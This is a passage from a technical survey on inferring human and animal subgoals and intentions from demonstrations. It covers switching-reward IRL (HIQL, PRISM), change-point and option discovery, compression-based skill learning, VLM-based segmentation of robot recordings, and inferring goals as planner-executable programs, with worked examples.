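They also changed the formula for noisy rationality. The old formula often located subgoals in the corners of a grid, even when the agent had walked straight up the middle. An agent that reaches a corner keeps bumping into the walls and staying there, so it collects the reward again and again. This inflates the value of moving towards the corner. Šošić and colleagues therefore rescale the values in each state so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

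$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min_{b} Q(s,b)}{\max_{b} Q(s,b) - \min_{b} Q(s,b)}.$$

The method doesn't require the person to reach each subgoal, which can simplify the explanation. Suppose someone heading for the stove turns aside to silence a phone and then carries on. If every subgoal has to be a place the person reached at the end of a step, the learner needs one at the spot where they turned aside. Without that restriction, a single subgoal at the stove explains the walk toward it both before and after the detour.

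To test the method, the researchers guided a robot arm by hand through several tasks and marked the subgoals. On average, the new method's error in locating the subgoals was more than 70% lower than that of Michini and How's method. Its error was usually about 1 cm, the width of the squares into which the researchers had divided the workspace. This is strong evidence that taking time into account improves the results on such tasks. However, the researchers assumed that each subgoal lay exactly where a marked segment ended, so the test couldn't detect a subgoal anywhere else.

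Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, judge an action by the whole route that follows it. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the subgoal. If the demonstrator needs $n$ steps and the shortest route takes $m$, the score is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{\,n-1}}{\gamma^{\,m-1}} = \gamma^{\,n-m}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a route with four unnecessary steps scores 0.66, even if its first step is in the right direction. A step away from the subgoal can still score 1 if an obstacle blocks the direct way. In Willibald and Lee's program, each step also has a characteristic range within which the contact forces and other measurements should stay. Their robot has to press two slides against a box before it can lock the box in place, and position alone doesn't show how hard to push. As few as three demonstrations were enough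 to learn such a task. The program assumes that every demonstration reaches every subgoal, so it would be a poor choice for recordings of failed attempts.

### Learning what the steps are called

The subgoals so far are positions or regions, which makes them hard to reuse. A condition such as "have wood" can be true anywhere on a map. *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives the learner demonstrations with short descriptions, such as "collect wood, then craft a boat". The training data doesn't define the terms or mark when each step ends. For each term, the learner trains a classifier $G$ that estimates whether the condition holds in a given state.

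The program uses dynamic programming to align each recording with its description. An alignment scores well if the actions in each part are efficient ways to complete the description. At every switch from one subgoal to the next, the program also adds

$$\log G_{\text{current}}(s) + \log\big(1 - G_{\text{next}}(s)\big),$$

which is highest when the current condition is true and the next one isn't true yet. Training then adjusts the classifiers to improve the scores and to make the right description score higher than wrong ones.

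An agent can start on a later step before finishing an earlier one. If it passes a tree on the way to a gold mine, it may collect wood for the boat first, and the program still recognises "mine gold, then craft a boat". A learner that expected the agent to take the shortest route to each subgoal in turn could not explain the detour.

In a game where an agent mines materials and crafts objects, Luo and colleagues' method completed 99.6% of familiar kinds of task and 97.8% of new combinations. An IRL method completed 36.5% and 1.8%, and behavioural cloning 11.2% and 0.8%. The results on new combinations matter more, because they show that the learner can reuse the meaning of each step. But the comparison with cloning also reflects a difference in planning, since the new program could search for a plan using an accurate model of the game, while the cloned policy had to act without one.

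The classifiers also show which subgoals usually come before others. For the game's longest tasks, using this information cut the search from 19,220 steps to 4,311 at a 70% success rate. Using the subgoals without their order made the search slower than using no subgoals, presumably because the program wasted time on pointless sequences.

The method needs a description for every demonstration and assumes that actions have predictable results. It also requires each condition to be false before its step begins. So in the kitchen with the cracker box, the instruction "clear the path, then put the bowl on the stove" would have no valid solution if nothing blocked the path, although a sensible cook would skip the first part.

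### Reward functions that switch

Other researchers let the whole reward function change during a recording. Much of this work studies animals, which can't describe what they were doing. In these papers, "intention" means the reward function the animal is following at a given moment.

In 2022, *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* described the reward as a mixture of several "goal maps" whose weights change smoothly over time. For example, a mouse's desire for water might gradually decrease. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) instead assume that intentions switch suddenly. In their method, HIQL, the probability of the next intention depends only on the present one. HIQL uses expectation-maximization (EM) to estimate the switching probabilities and the reward functions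 together.

Zhu and colleagues applied HIQL to mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which had water. For thirsty mice, a model with two intentions scored best under a standard penalty for complexity. The researchers named these intentions "thirsty", in which the mouse went straight to the water, and "tired", in which it returned to the entrance and stayed there. Mice that had free access to water elsewhere also returned to the entrance, but their other intention was to linger in the maze.

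HIQL predicted the mice's movements better than the smooth model, and Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that intentions change in steps. It's only modest evidence, because the two methods also estimate rewards differently. In their simulation, HIQL was better even when both methods had a single intention, so switching can't explain that difference. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) still models gradual change, using a reward whose weights vary over time, but it checks the recovered rewards only in settings with discrete states.

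In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, mice chose between two spouts, and the one that gave water changed from time to time. The program found three intentions. Under the first, the mouse returned to a spout that had just given water and switched after a failure, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. Under the second, it chose at random after a failure (64% correct), and under the third, it nearly always switched (56% correct). A thirsty mouse presumably wants water throughout, so these look like three strategies for one goal. A change in the inferred reward function can therefore mean that the agent has changed its method but not its goal.

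HIQL also has no memory, so a mouse that has just drunk is as likely to switch intentions as one that hasn't found the water, if both have the same current intention. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of switching depends on where the animal is, and the reward can depend on the last few places it visited. The second change requires much more computation. With 127 locations, remembering two at a time gives $127^2$, or 16,129, combinations, and remembering three gives about two million.

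### PRISM

The Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model (PRISM) by Sheng and colleagues uses a small recurrent neural network as the memory. At step $i$, the network receives an observation $\varphi_i$ and outputs a weight $f_\theta(\varphi_i)_k$ for each intention $k$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The weights add up to one.

PRISM uses EM. It first combines the network's weights with how well each intention explains the action:

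$$w_{i,k} = \frac{f_\theta(\varphi_i)_k\;\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_\theta(\varphi_i)_j\;\pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

For the mouse that turned left, equal weights gave a probability of 0.82 that it was going home. If the network's input shows that the mouse hasn't drunk for a long time, the network might give "home" a weight of only 0.1. The probability is then $0.09/(0.09+0.18)$, or 0.33, and the left turn is more likely to be a mistake by a mouse that wants water.

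PRISM then updates the network and the reward functions separately. It adjusts the network to increase

$$\sum_i \sum_k w_{i,k} \log f_\theta(\varphi_i)_k,$$

which moves the network's weights towards the probabilities it has just calculated. For each intention, it chooses the reward function $r_k$ that maximises

$$\sum_i w_{i,k} \log \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy of a noisily rational agent with that reward function. The equations for this policy are the three from maximum-entropy IRL, except that $Q$ uses the highest value available in the next state in place of the smoothed $V(s')$.

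Sheng and colleagues prove that the two updates don't interfere with each other. The program can solve the equations for $r_k$ directly, so the reward update doesn't need a long search. These equations leave one number free in every state, as in Cao and colleagues' result, so each recovered reward function is one of many that fit. The boundaries depend on the policies, so this ambiguity in the rewards doesn't affect them.

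The first test used a simulated agent in a grid of 25 squares. The agent tries to reach one corner but may give up and return to the opposite one. Each time it hits a barrier, a hidden counter $c$ goes up by one and the agent changes its goal with probability $0.15c$, up to 0.9. The chance of giving up is 15% at the first barrier and 45% at the third. HIQL can't represent this changing probability because it has no record of earlier barriers. PRISM predicted the agent's actions best, and in the example Sheng and colleagues show, its estimate of the current goal followed the counter closely.

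PRISM's advantage in recovering the two policies was smaller. For the policy of giving up, its error was 5.60, against 6.12 for HIQL. For the policy of reaching the goal, PRISM's error was 2.40 and HIQL's was 2.51. A method with only one intention had a lower error on that policy, 2.06, although the paper's text describes PRISM's error as the lowest for both policies.

The researchers then used recordings of the thirsty mice in the maze, divided into 238 stretches of 500 steps, and set PRISM to look for three intentions. It found one policy for reaching the water, one for going home and one for wandering around the outer parts of the maze. A penalty discouraged rapid switching, and the boundaries between intentions tended to coincide with visits to the water or the entrance. Because these visits are independent of the model's labels, the match is good evidence that the boundaries are meaningful.

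PRISM's average log-likelihood on recordings left out of training was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. The typical probability assigned to the mouse's actual move was therefore 0.52 for PRISM and 0.48 for SWIRL.

That comparison may favour PRISM unfairly. At each step, the network's input includes the action the mouse has just taken, which is the action the model is supposed to predict. Suppose mice turn left or right at a junction at random. A model that predicts the turn without access to it scores $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. But if one intention always produces a left turn and another always produces a right turn, a network given the turn can select the matching intention and score 0. Sheng and colleagues don't give a formula for the test score, so it's unclear whether this happened. The penalty for switching intentions would have limited the effect in the maze. Including the action is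 much less of a problem if the aim is only to divide a finished recording into steps.

The test score is also a poor guide to the number of intentions. In the maze, it kept improving with more intentions, from −0.87 with one to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. The researchers chose three because the gains shrank after that, the three had recognisable meanings, and SWIRL's main results used the same number.

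### Four phases of a robot's movements

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. PRISM needs a limited number of states and actions, so the researchers sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups of similar scenes and the arm's movements into 32 groups. On average, a recording passes through only about eight of the scene groups.

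Using four intentions and no labels, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". In their examples, the boundaries are sharp and look consistent across different objects and surroundings. Using five or more intentions produced very short segments, some just small adjustments of the gripper, even though the test score continued to rise.

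This is useful for dividing recordings into manageable pieces, but I don't think it shows that PRISM found the operators' goals. One of its "intentions" covers both moving towards an object and moving away from it, which makes sense as a type of movement but not as a goal. Sheng and colleagues also didn't compare PRISM's boundaries with ones marked by people, or with ones from a method that groups similar movements without modelling goals.

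PRISM's assumptions matter more for a robot than for a mouse in a maze. The user has to choose the number of intentions, and the program needs the probability that each action leads to each state. These probabilities are easy to specify for a maze, but for a robot arm they have to come from the recordings. About a quarter of the scene groups in a recording appear only once in it, which leaves little evidence about what other actions would have done there. Sorting movements into 32 groups also loses detail that delicate tasks require, and the researchers suggest replacing this part.

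PRISM also works only on complete recordings, so a robot can't yet use it to follow a person's intentions as they change. It computes each policy $\pi_k$ by planning with one reward function, on the assumption that this function will never change. A mouse that goes for water and then home may fit this assumption well enough, but a cook who takes a bowl out early because the soup will soon be ready doesn't. The cook's reason for taking out the bowl belongs to a later step.

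In the kitchen example with the cracker box, PRISM would probably label the first part of the recording as approach, grasp and carry whether the person was tidying or clearing the way. To distinguish these goals, it would need a different reward function for each, and recordings in which the goals lead to different actions.

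## Dividing demonstrations by patterns in movement, control and images

PRISM uses a reward function for each intention to help place its boundaries. Many methods instead look for a change in something easier to measure, such as how the arm moves, which rule seems to control it, what the camera records or whether the gripper is open. This usually takes less computation, and it works even if nobody knows what the demonstrator might have wanted. However, a change in the recording doesn't always mean a change of subgoal.

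### Changes in movement

*Change-point detection* looks for moments when the statistics of a signal change. Suppose someone carries a bowl to the stove and lowers it onto the burner, and successive readings of the hand's speed are 10, 12, 11, 11, 3, 1, 2 and 2 cm per second. If a program describes all eight readings by their average, 6.5, the squared errors add up to 166. If it puts a boundary after the fourth reading, the two averages are 11 and 2, and the squared errors add up to 4.

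Adding boundaries never increases the error, so the program also needs a penalty for each one. With a penalty of 10, one boundary gives a total of 14, compared with 166 for none. A second boundary would raise the total, because it would add 10 and remove at most the remaining 4 units of error.

This calculation doesn't reveal whether a later movement is the same kind as an earlier one. Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations*, wanted a robot to recognise such repeats, so that it could pool several examples of a skill. They used a *switching dynamical model*, which gives each skill its own rule for how the arm's position changes:

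$$y_t = A_{z_t}\, y_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Here $y_t$ describes the position, orientation and gripper opening at time $t$, $z_t$ is the skill in use, $A_{z_t}$ is that skill's matrix, and $e_t$ is noise. If $y$ were just the hand's distance from a block, $A = 0.8$ would describe a reach that covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each reading, and $A = 1$ would describe a hand that stays still.

*Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process* (2011) introduced the model and applied it to motion-capture recordings of people, without using a preset list of behaviours. Each recording can contain a different subset of a shared library of skills, and the program infers how many skills are in the library.

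The model also learns a bias towards staying in the same skill. Suppose each of three skills has a 98% chance of continuing at the next reading and a 1% chance of switching to each of the other two. Explaining one odd reading as a switch to another skill and back means multiplying by 0.01 twice instead of by 0.98 twice. The other skill would have to predict that reading about 9,600 times better to make up for this, so a small wobble doesn't usually produce a boundary.

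In simulation, Niekum and colleagues' robot picked up a red block, returned to its starting pose, put the block on a green one and returned again. The program found much the same skills in all five demonstrations, although the speeds and block positions differed. Dividing the demonstrations into skills didn't identify the target of each movement, so the researchers compared where the segments ended relative to each block and to the robot's torso. If the end points cluster around one position relative to the red block, the robot shifts its target whenever that block moves. This applies the earlier argument that whatever stays constant across demonstrations may be part of the goal.

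The robot then carried out the task in five new layouts, though in one the red block fell off because the camera had missed part of the green block.

Comparing end points revealed more about the goal than dividing the movement did. In one test, a real robot had to pick up a marker and draw an X in a checkbox. The program classed reaching for the marker and drawing the X as one skill because the arm's position changed similarly in both, and only the end points distinguished them. In three of the seven demonstrations, the program also counted a twitch of the robot's shoulder as an extra skill, apparently caused by the teacher first touching the arm.

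### Changes in control

The same policy can produce different movements. For example, a robot arm that always reaches for the nearest cup moves left in one kitchen and right in another. *Option discovery* therefore groups segments of a recording by the policy that could have produced them.

Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, assume that a high-level policy $\eta(h \mid s)$ chooses a skill $h$. The skill's own policy $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ then chooses the actions, and after each one the skill stops with probability $\psi_h(s)$. The recordings don't show which skill is active or when it stops, so a variant of EM infers both while fitting $\eta$, $\pi_h$ and $\psi_h$ to the recordings. Unlike PRISM, the method doesn't require knowledge of what each action leads to.

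Suppose the arm has been following a carrying skill, which gives the next recorded action a probability of 0.05, while a pouring skill gives it 0.9. Each skill has a 10% chance of stopping at any step, and the high-level policy chooses pouring half the time. Continuing to carry then has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, and switching to pouring has a weight of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, so the two explanations are equally likely after one surprising action. If the action after that has the same probabilities under each skill, a switch at the first action becomes 18 times as likely as no switch.

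In a simulated grid of rooms, Fox and colleagues' program found four simple skills, which moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms or from side to side. It then combined these into four larger skills, each taking the agent to a particular room. The larger skills look a lot like subgoals, probably because the layout leaves few other patterns to find. On recordings of robot-assisted surgery, the program's divisions matched expert annotation with 72% accuracy.

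The user has to set the number of skills in advance. *DDCO* (2017), which extends the method to continuous movements, chooses the number by cross-validation, comparing how well versions with different numbers of skills predict recordings left out of training. This may select too many skills, since PRISM's score on such recordings kept rising after the extra intentions had stopped being meaningful.

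CompILE, which Kipf and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns sub-policies and their boundaries together.

### One skill for everything, or one for every step

Predicting the recorded actions well doesn't guarantee useful skills. If every skill stops after one step, the probability of an action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h \eta(h \mid s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s).$$

If an ordinary cloned policy already fits the recordings as well as possible, a program can match it exactly by using a single skill that is identical to that policy and never stops. The program then places no boundaries in the recordings.

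It can also match the cloned policy with one skill for each action. The "left" skill goes left once and then stops, and the high-level policy chooses it as often as the cloned policy would go left. This puts a boundary after every step. Both solutions make the recordings just as probable as the cloned policy does, so the score can't rule out either one.

Fox and colleagues sometimes use a high-level policy that chooses every skill equally often, to make it easier to learn several levels of skills. This also prevents the solution with one skill per action, because with four such skills, every action would have a probability of only a quarter in every state. It doesn't prevent the other solution, because all four skills could be copies of the cloned policy.

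### Charging for each skill

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues proposed compression as a remedy. Their program searches for the set of skills that gives the shortest description of the recordings, including the length of the description of the skills themselves.

With four primitive actions, each step takes two bits, so twelve steps take 24 bits. Suppose the twelve steps are three repeats of the same four-step sequence. Storing that sequence as a skill takes 8 bits. There are now five symbols, the four actions and the skill, so each use of the skill takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, and three uses bring the total to about 15 bits. The table compares this with the two useless solutions.

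| Skills in the library | Bits to store the skills | Bits to write the sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| One four-step skill | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| One twelve-step skill | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| One skill for each action | 8 | 36 | 44 |

The twelve-step skill doesn't shorten the program because the program uses it only once, and the one-step skills make every choice longer to specify without covering more steps. Real demonstrations never repeat exactly, so a practical version has to store policies and also encode whatever they fail to predict.

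Compression finds recurring sequences, which aren't necessarily steps towards a subgoal. Suppose clearing away the cracker box takes four actions and putting the bowl on the stove takes another four. If all six recordings contain both, storing everything as one eight-step skill takes about 30 bits in total, compared with 47 for two separate skills, so the shorter description has no boundary between the box and the bowl. If the box is in the way in only two of the six recordings, two separate skills give the shorter description, at 37 bits, compared with 40 for keeping the eight-step skill and adding one for the bowl.

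A researcher can therefore make this boundary appear by recording some kitchens without the box.

### Changes in the picture

The Universal Visual Decomposer needs only images. It works back from the last frame of a recording to find where visual progress towards that frame began. An image network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how different the frames look.

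Suppose someone opens a cupboard, takes out a bowl and closes the door. Eight frames from the recording have distances of 5, 6, 7, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 from the last frame. Going backwards from the end, the distance rises until the fourth frame, where the door is wide open, and then falls. Progress towards the final scene therefore began there, so the program makes that frame the previous subgoal and repeats the calculation for the frames before it.

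This works well when one step undoes part of an earlier one, such as closing a door that was opened earlier. But when someone clears three plates from a table, removing each plate brings the scene closer to an empty table. Unless the moving hand changes the distances enough, all three removals are grouped into one step.

Another approach compares frames with their neighbours. In *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for moments when the frames before and after form two distinct groups, each made up of similar frames. They compared this method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a *vision-language model* (VLM), which is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a scene. On short everyday videos, they counted a boundary as correct if its distance from one marked by a person was no more than 5% of the video's length.

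| Method | Share of its boundaries that were correct | Share of human boundaries found |
|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 85% | 55% |
| Image similarity alone | 69% | 75% |
| Image similarity, then VLM | 69% | 81% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the VLM is better at refining proposed boundaries than at finding them. But the gain from refinement came almost entirely from boundaries marked by humans that image similarity had missed. The prompt let the VLM add boundaries as well as move or delete them, so a list of candidates seems to have helped it find more.

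Kang and colleagues also had ten people and the VLM accept or reject 100 proposed boundaries from long first-person videos. The VLM ranked sixth of the eleven judges in agreement with the majority. The people often disagreed with each other, so this rank is only limited evidence that the VLM judges boundaries well. On the 23 boundaries where all ten people agreed, the VLM gave the same answer 87% of the time.

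### Grasps, releases and names

Robot recordings include the state of the gripper, which ordinary videos lack. A grasp or release usually changes which objects the robot can move, so it is a natural place to divide a manipulation task.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiate-and-Inject*, combined this signal with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to label LIBERO demonstrations:

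1. GPT-4o reads the written task and its goal condition, then lists the subtasks.
2. A program divides each recording at changes in the gripper and the action, using grasps and releases as anchors.
3. GPT-4o looks at eight frames from each segment and picks the subtask that matches best.
4. The program repeats this question five times and keeps the most common answer.
5. People check the segments on which the answers disagreed too much.

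Voting helps if the mistakes are independent. A model that is right 80% of the time would then give at least three correct answers out of five 94% of the time. But if a hand hides the object in all eight frames, the model may make the same mistake five times, and because the answers agree, nobody will check the segment.

The list of subtasks comes from the instruction, so the VLM only has to match each segment to a subtask, not infer the task from the demonstration. *SPARC* (2026) similarly uses a language model to match detected grasp cycles with the instruction.

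The number of steps in a demonstration depends on the labelling rules. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as a single subtask. Wei, Wang and colleagues' *RoboAtom* (2026), a collection of 1.45 million labelled robot recordings, separates picking up from placing. Moving a bowl to the stove is therefore one step under the first set of rules and two under the second. People similarly divide actions at coarse or fine boundaries, but here a researcher chooses the level for the whole dataset.

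### How closely VLM boundaries match people's

Wei and colleagues tested several VLMs on 500 robot recordings in which people had marked 4,018 steps. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, scored 63.4 out of 100 for getting the steps in the right order but only 28.0 for timing. A predicted step counted toward the timing score only if it overlapped with a human-marked step for at least 70% of the total time covered by the two.

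This is a strict test for short steps. If a person marks a two-second step and the model places it half a second late, the two versions overlap for 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds they cover together, or 60%. The models saw two frames per second, so an error of one frame was too much. In the recordings with nine or more steps, about a fifth of the actions lasted less than two seconds.

The models also found the wrong number of steps, so timing errors can't explain everything. The four VLMs that Wei and colleagues analysed found about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many steps as people did in recordings with up to four steps, but only about half to two thirds as many in recordings with at least nine. Telling a model to divide every recording more finely or more coarsely therefore can't correct both errors.

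Human labelling costs about $100 per hour of video, so Wei and colleagues also developed PhysExtend, which copies boundaries from one labelled recording to others of the same task. It looks for similar positions, durations and gripper events, and uses dynamic programming to choose all the boundaries together. Human reviewers judged every step correct in 69% of recordings, compared with 46% for GPT-5.6-sol.

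PhysExtend's task was easier, though, because it was given the expected steps and their order in advance. It can't be used on its own for a task that some demonstrators perform with an extra step. For example, some recordings of a sweeping task ended after the sweeping, while others also showed the rubbish being emptied into a bin. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded such tasks from copying.

They also trained a smaller VLM on their labels. It scored 41.0 on timing, well above GPT-5.6-sol, but still had trouble with long recordings. Several other projects rely less on the VLM for timing. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) takes the boundaries from movement signals and uses a VLM to describe what happens between them. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a VLM proposes segments, which people then filter and refine.

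### When a step isn't a subgoal

In simple pick-and-place tasks, steps and subgoals often coincide. "Bowl in hand" becomes true when the gripper closes, and "bowl on stove" becomes true when it opens. A program that divides the recording at these events can find the right conditions without inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

Pauses are less reliable signs of a boundary, since a cook who stops to check which burner is hot still intends to put the bowl on the stove. Niekum and colleagues removed the pauses between movements in their simulated demonstrations because the pauses would have revealed the boundaries. *From Foundation to Application* allows a boundary at a sustained pause if the pause marks a move to a new subgoal, so the VLM has to judge the pause's purpose. *RoboAtom* instead instructs its VLM to attach idle time to the nearest meaningful action. Spisak, Kerzel and Wermter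 (2024) found in *Robotic Imitation of Human Actions* that long periods of inaction and unusually long grasps could cause errors in a program that learned to divide videos of a person moving objects.

A change of grip causes the opposite problem, a clear gripper event with no change of subgoal. Suppose someone carrying a bowl to the stove puts it down halfway, picks it up again by the rim and continues. A program that tracks only the gripper would count two complete pick-and-place actions. The guidelines for Macrodata's *WGO Bench*, a set of labelled recordings, exclude small adjustments of pose and generally require a visible change of state. But the bowl visibly comes to rest on the counter, so this rule might not remove the extra steps either. Someone would have to recognise that the person put the bowl down only to change grip.

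Some subgoals produce no gripper event. A robot can push a drawer shut with its gripper closed throughout, and a cook waiting for water to boil may not move. Images can help with these cases, and they can also show whether a movement near an object is related to it. *VOLT* (2026), which uses a VLM to decide which parts of a task a robot can speed up, contrasts an arm that happens to pass close to a cup with one that is reaching to grasp it.

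Treating a step as a command instead of a condition can also make a robot do unnecessary work. In Hou and colleagues' tests on a real robot, a policy given a list of subtasks succeeded in 73% of trials on average, compared with 67% for one given only the final goal. But the policy with the list sometimes tried to open a lid that was already open.

Even when a step ends can depend on its purpose. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) refines boundaries by looking for the first frame in which the subtask's goal is visibly achieved. In the cracker box example, if the VLM names the first subtask "put the box in storage", that frame comes when the box reaches the storage area. But if the person only wanted to clear the path to the stove, they achieved the subgoal earlier, when the box had just left the path and was still in their hand.

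## Writing the inferred intention as a program a planner can run

Dividing the cracker box recording at the right frames doesn't show why the person moved the box. Huang and colleagues tried to determine the reason by comparing the box's movement with what each possible intention would have required.

Huang and colleagues' program tracks every object in a video and starts a new segment when a different object begins to move. It considers two purposes for each movement. One is that a condition became true, such as a box being in storage. The other, which they call a *motion predicate*, is that the object stopped blocking a later movement, such as a box no longer being in the way of a bowl. The program draws a convex outline around the bowl's later path and counts the box as out of the way if it is outside that outline.

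Suppose the box travels from $s$ to $q$ along a path that costs $C$, and let $C^*(x,g)$ be the lowest cost of achieving purpose $g$ from position $x$. The probability of the path under $g$ is proportional to

$$e^{-C - C^*(q,g) + C^*(s,g)},$$

which is highest when the path wastes nothing on the way to $g$. In the difficult case, the box ends up both in storage and out of the way. $C^*(q,g)$ is then zero for both purposes and $C$ is the same for both, so from even odds

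$$\frac{P(\text{tidying})}{P(\text{clearing})} = e^{\,C^*(s,\,\text{storage})\, -\, C^*(s,\,\text{clear})}.$$

If reaching storage costs 5 and reaching the nearest clear spot costs 1, the probability of tidying is 0.98. But if the bowl later passes over the near edge of the storage area, reaching storage might cost 3 and getting clear 5, and the probability of tidying falls to 0.12. Starting from even odds, the earlier planner calculation could never favour clearing, because every plan for tidying puts the box in storage.

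In this difficult case, the answer depends on where the box started and which way the bowl went afterwards. The box's exact route cancels out, even though Huang and colleagues describe their method as finding the intention in the details of the movement.

They tested the method on 96 videos of 24 cooking tasks, in which a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocked one of the steps. Moving the obstacle to a new region was part of the goal in only some of the tasks. The program recovered the exact goal 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the best earlier method and 29% for a version without the motion predicate. The gain of "over 20%" that they report is the difference from the earlier method in percentage points. These figures measure only whether the inferred goal was right. Separately, a robot used a goal inferred from one of these videos to cook spam in a real kitchen. The person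 in the video had moved a sugar box, but the robot left its own sugar box alone because it wasn't in the way.

A goal like `in_storage(cracker_box)` names a particular object, so a robot can't use it to decide what to do with a box of cereal. Writing the goal as a program makes it more general.

### A program instead of a list

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer short Python functions from one to three demonstrations. Each function takes the objects in a scene and returns conditions for a task-and-motion planner to achieve. In this style, the clearing reading could be written as:

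```python
def explanation(env):
    bowls = [o for o in env if o.type == "bowl"]
    return Achieve({On(b, stove) for b in bowls})
```

The function doesn't mention the cracker box because the planner moves whatever blocks the way. If the intention were to tidy up, the function would need another condition requiring boxes to be in storage. A function can also put conditions in order, choose objects by size or number, or constrain how the robot moves them.

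One of Zandonati and colleagues' real-world tasks was to put fruit in a bowl and then stand utensils upright in a cup. Their method, RIR, handles tasks like this in five stages.

1. **Reconstruction.** A VLM names the objects, and other programs recover their shapes and positions. RIR converts each frame into a list of true statements, such as which object is on which. It assumes that a held object moves rigidly with the gripper and that everything else stays still.
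2. **Proposal.** The VLM sees the demonstrations and writes several candidate functions. One candidate might put the fruit away first, and another the utensils.
3. **Checking.** RIR looks through the lists for moments when each stage's conditions became true in the required order. A function that fails this check gets a probability of zero.
4. **Comparison.** The planner generates other ways to achieve the same goal. RIR then estimates how likely a sensible person with that goal would have been to act as the demonstrator did.
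5. **Revision.** The VLM receives the scores and a description of any failures, and proposes better functions.

In the example, the planner's feedback showed that a candidate had the two stages in the wrong order. The VLM kept the better order and added a requirement that the utensils stay upright, giving common sense as the reason. RIR could then check this requirement against the demonstrations. After the last round, RIR keeps the highest-scoring function and uses the planner to carry it out in new scenes.

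### Choosing a plan and choosing a motion

The comparison in stage 4 uses noisy rationality twice, once for choosing a plan and once for carrying it out, because a person can do one well and the other badly. A *plan* here is a sequence of symbolic steps, such as "pick up the mug, put it on the coaster", and many different motions can carry out the same plan.

For a plan $\pi$ and goal $g$, the probability of a motion $\tau$ that satisfies both is

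$$P(\tau \mid \pi, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta_{\text{motion}}\, C(\tau)}}{Z_\pi},$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the motion's cost and $Z_\pi$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To estimate $Z_\pi$, the planner samples $N$ motions for the plan and averages $e^{-\beta_{\text{motion}} C}$ over them, counting failed attempts as zero. The plan's own cost is then

$$F_\pi = -\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{motion}}}\log Z_\pi,$$

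and the probability that the person chooses it is proportional to $e^{-\beta_{\text{plan}} F_\pi}$. Zandonati and colleagues call $F_\pi$ the *free energy*, after a similar quantity in physics. Multiplying the probability of a plan by the probability of the observed motion under it, and adding up the results for all the plans that fit the demonstration, gives the main part of the function's score.

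A plan has low free energy when it has many low-cost ways to succeed. Suppose a person can put a mug straight on a coaster or pull the coaster closer first. The planner samples four motions for each plan. All four direct motions work and cost 3 each. Only one of the four motions that pull the coaster works, and it costs 2. With both $\beta$s equal to 1, the direct plan has a free energy of 3 and the other has $2 + \ln 4$, or 3.39, so the person chooses the direct plan 60% of the time. If RIR scored each plan only by its lowest-cost motion, the person would choose the direct plan 27% of the time.

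This fits the idea that people prefer plans that leave room for error. It also makes the score less sensitive to a single lucky sample, although the score still depends on how the planner generates its samples. For example, if the planner is bad at finding ways to pull a coaster, pulling one will look like a strange choice.

The score also depends on the cost function, which in RIR mainly counts distance and time. Someone with a full mug may pull the coaster closer to avoid spilling, and Zandonati and colleagues point out that adding the risk of spilling to the cost function could make this the more rational plan. Without that addition, RIR might treat moving the coaster as evidence of another goal.

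### Why keeping the mug upright counts as evidence

Suppose the person keeps the mug upright all the way to the coaster. This satisfies three possible goals: put the mug down, put it on the coaster, and put it on the coaster while keeping it upright. A method that checks only whether the demonstration satisfies each goal can't choose between them.

Someone who cared only about getting the mug to the coaster could have tilted it in many ways without extra effort. Suppose only one in twenty low-effort motions to the coaster keeps the mug upright. The observed motion is then twenty times as likely if the person also meant to keep the mug upright.

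Estimating this share takes some care. If the planner already knows that the mug must stay upright, every motion it proposes will be upright, so the requirement will seem to rule out nothing. RIR therefore samples motions for the weaker goal and measures how much of their total weight also satisfies the stronger one. A very specific goal may rule out every sample, so RIR adds the requirements one at a time. If $r_\ell$ is the share that survives when requirement $\ell$ is added, the credit for the full goal is

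$$\Delta = -\sum_\ell \log r_\ell.$$

Suppose one in ten efficient ways of putting the mug down leaves it on the coaster, and one in twenty of those keeps it upright. The credit is then $\ln 10 + \ln 20$, or about 5.3, which multiplies the odds of the full goal, relative to just putting the mug down, by 200. A requirement that every efficient motion already satisfies adds no credit.

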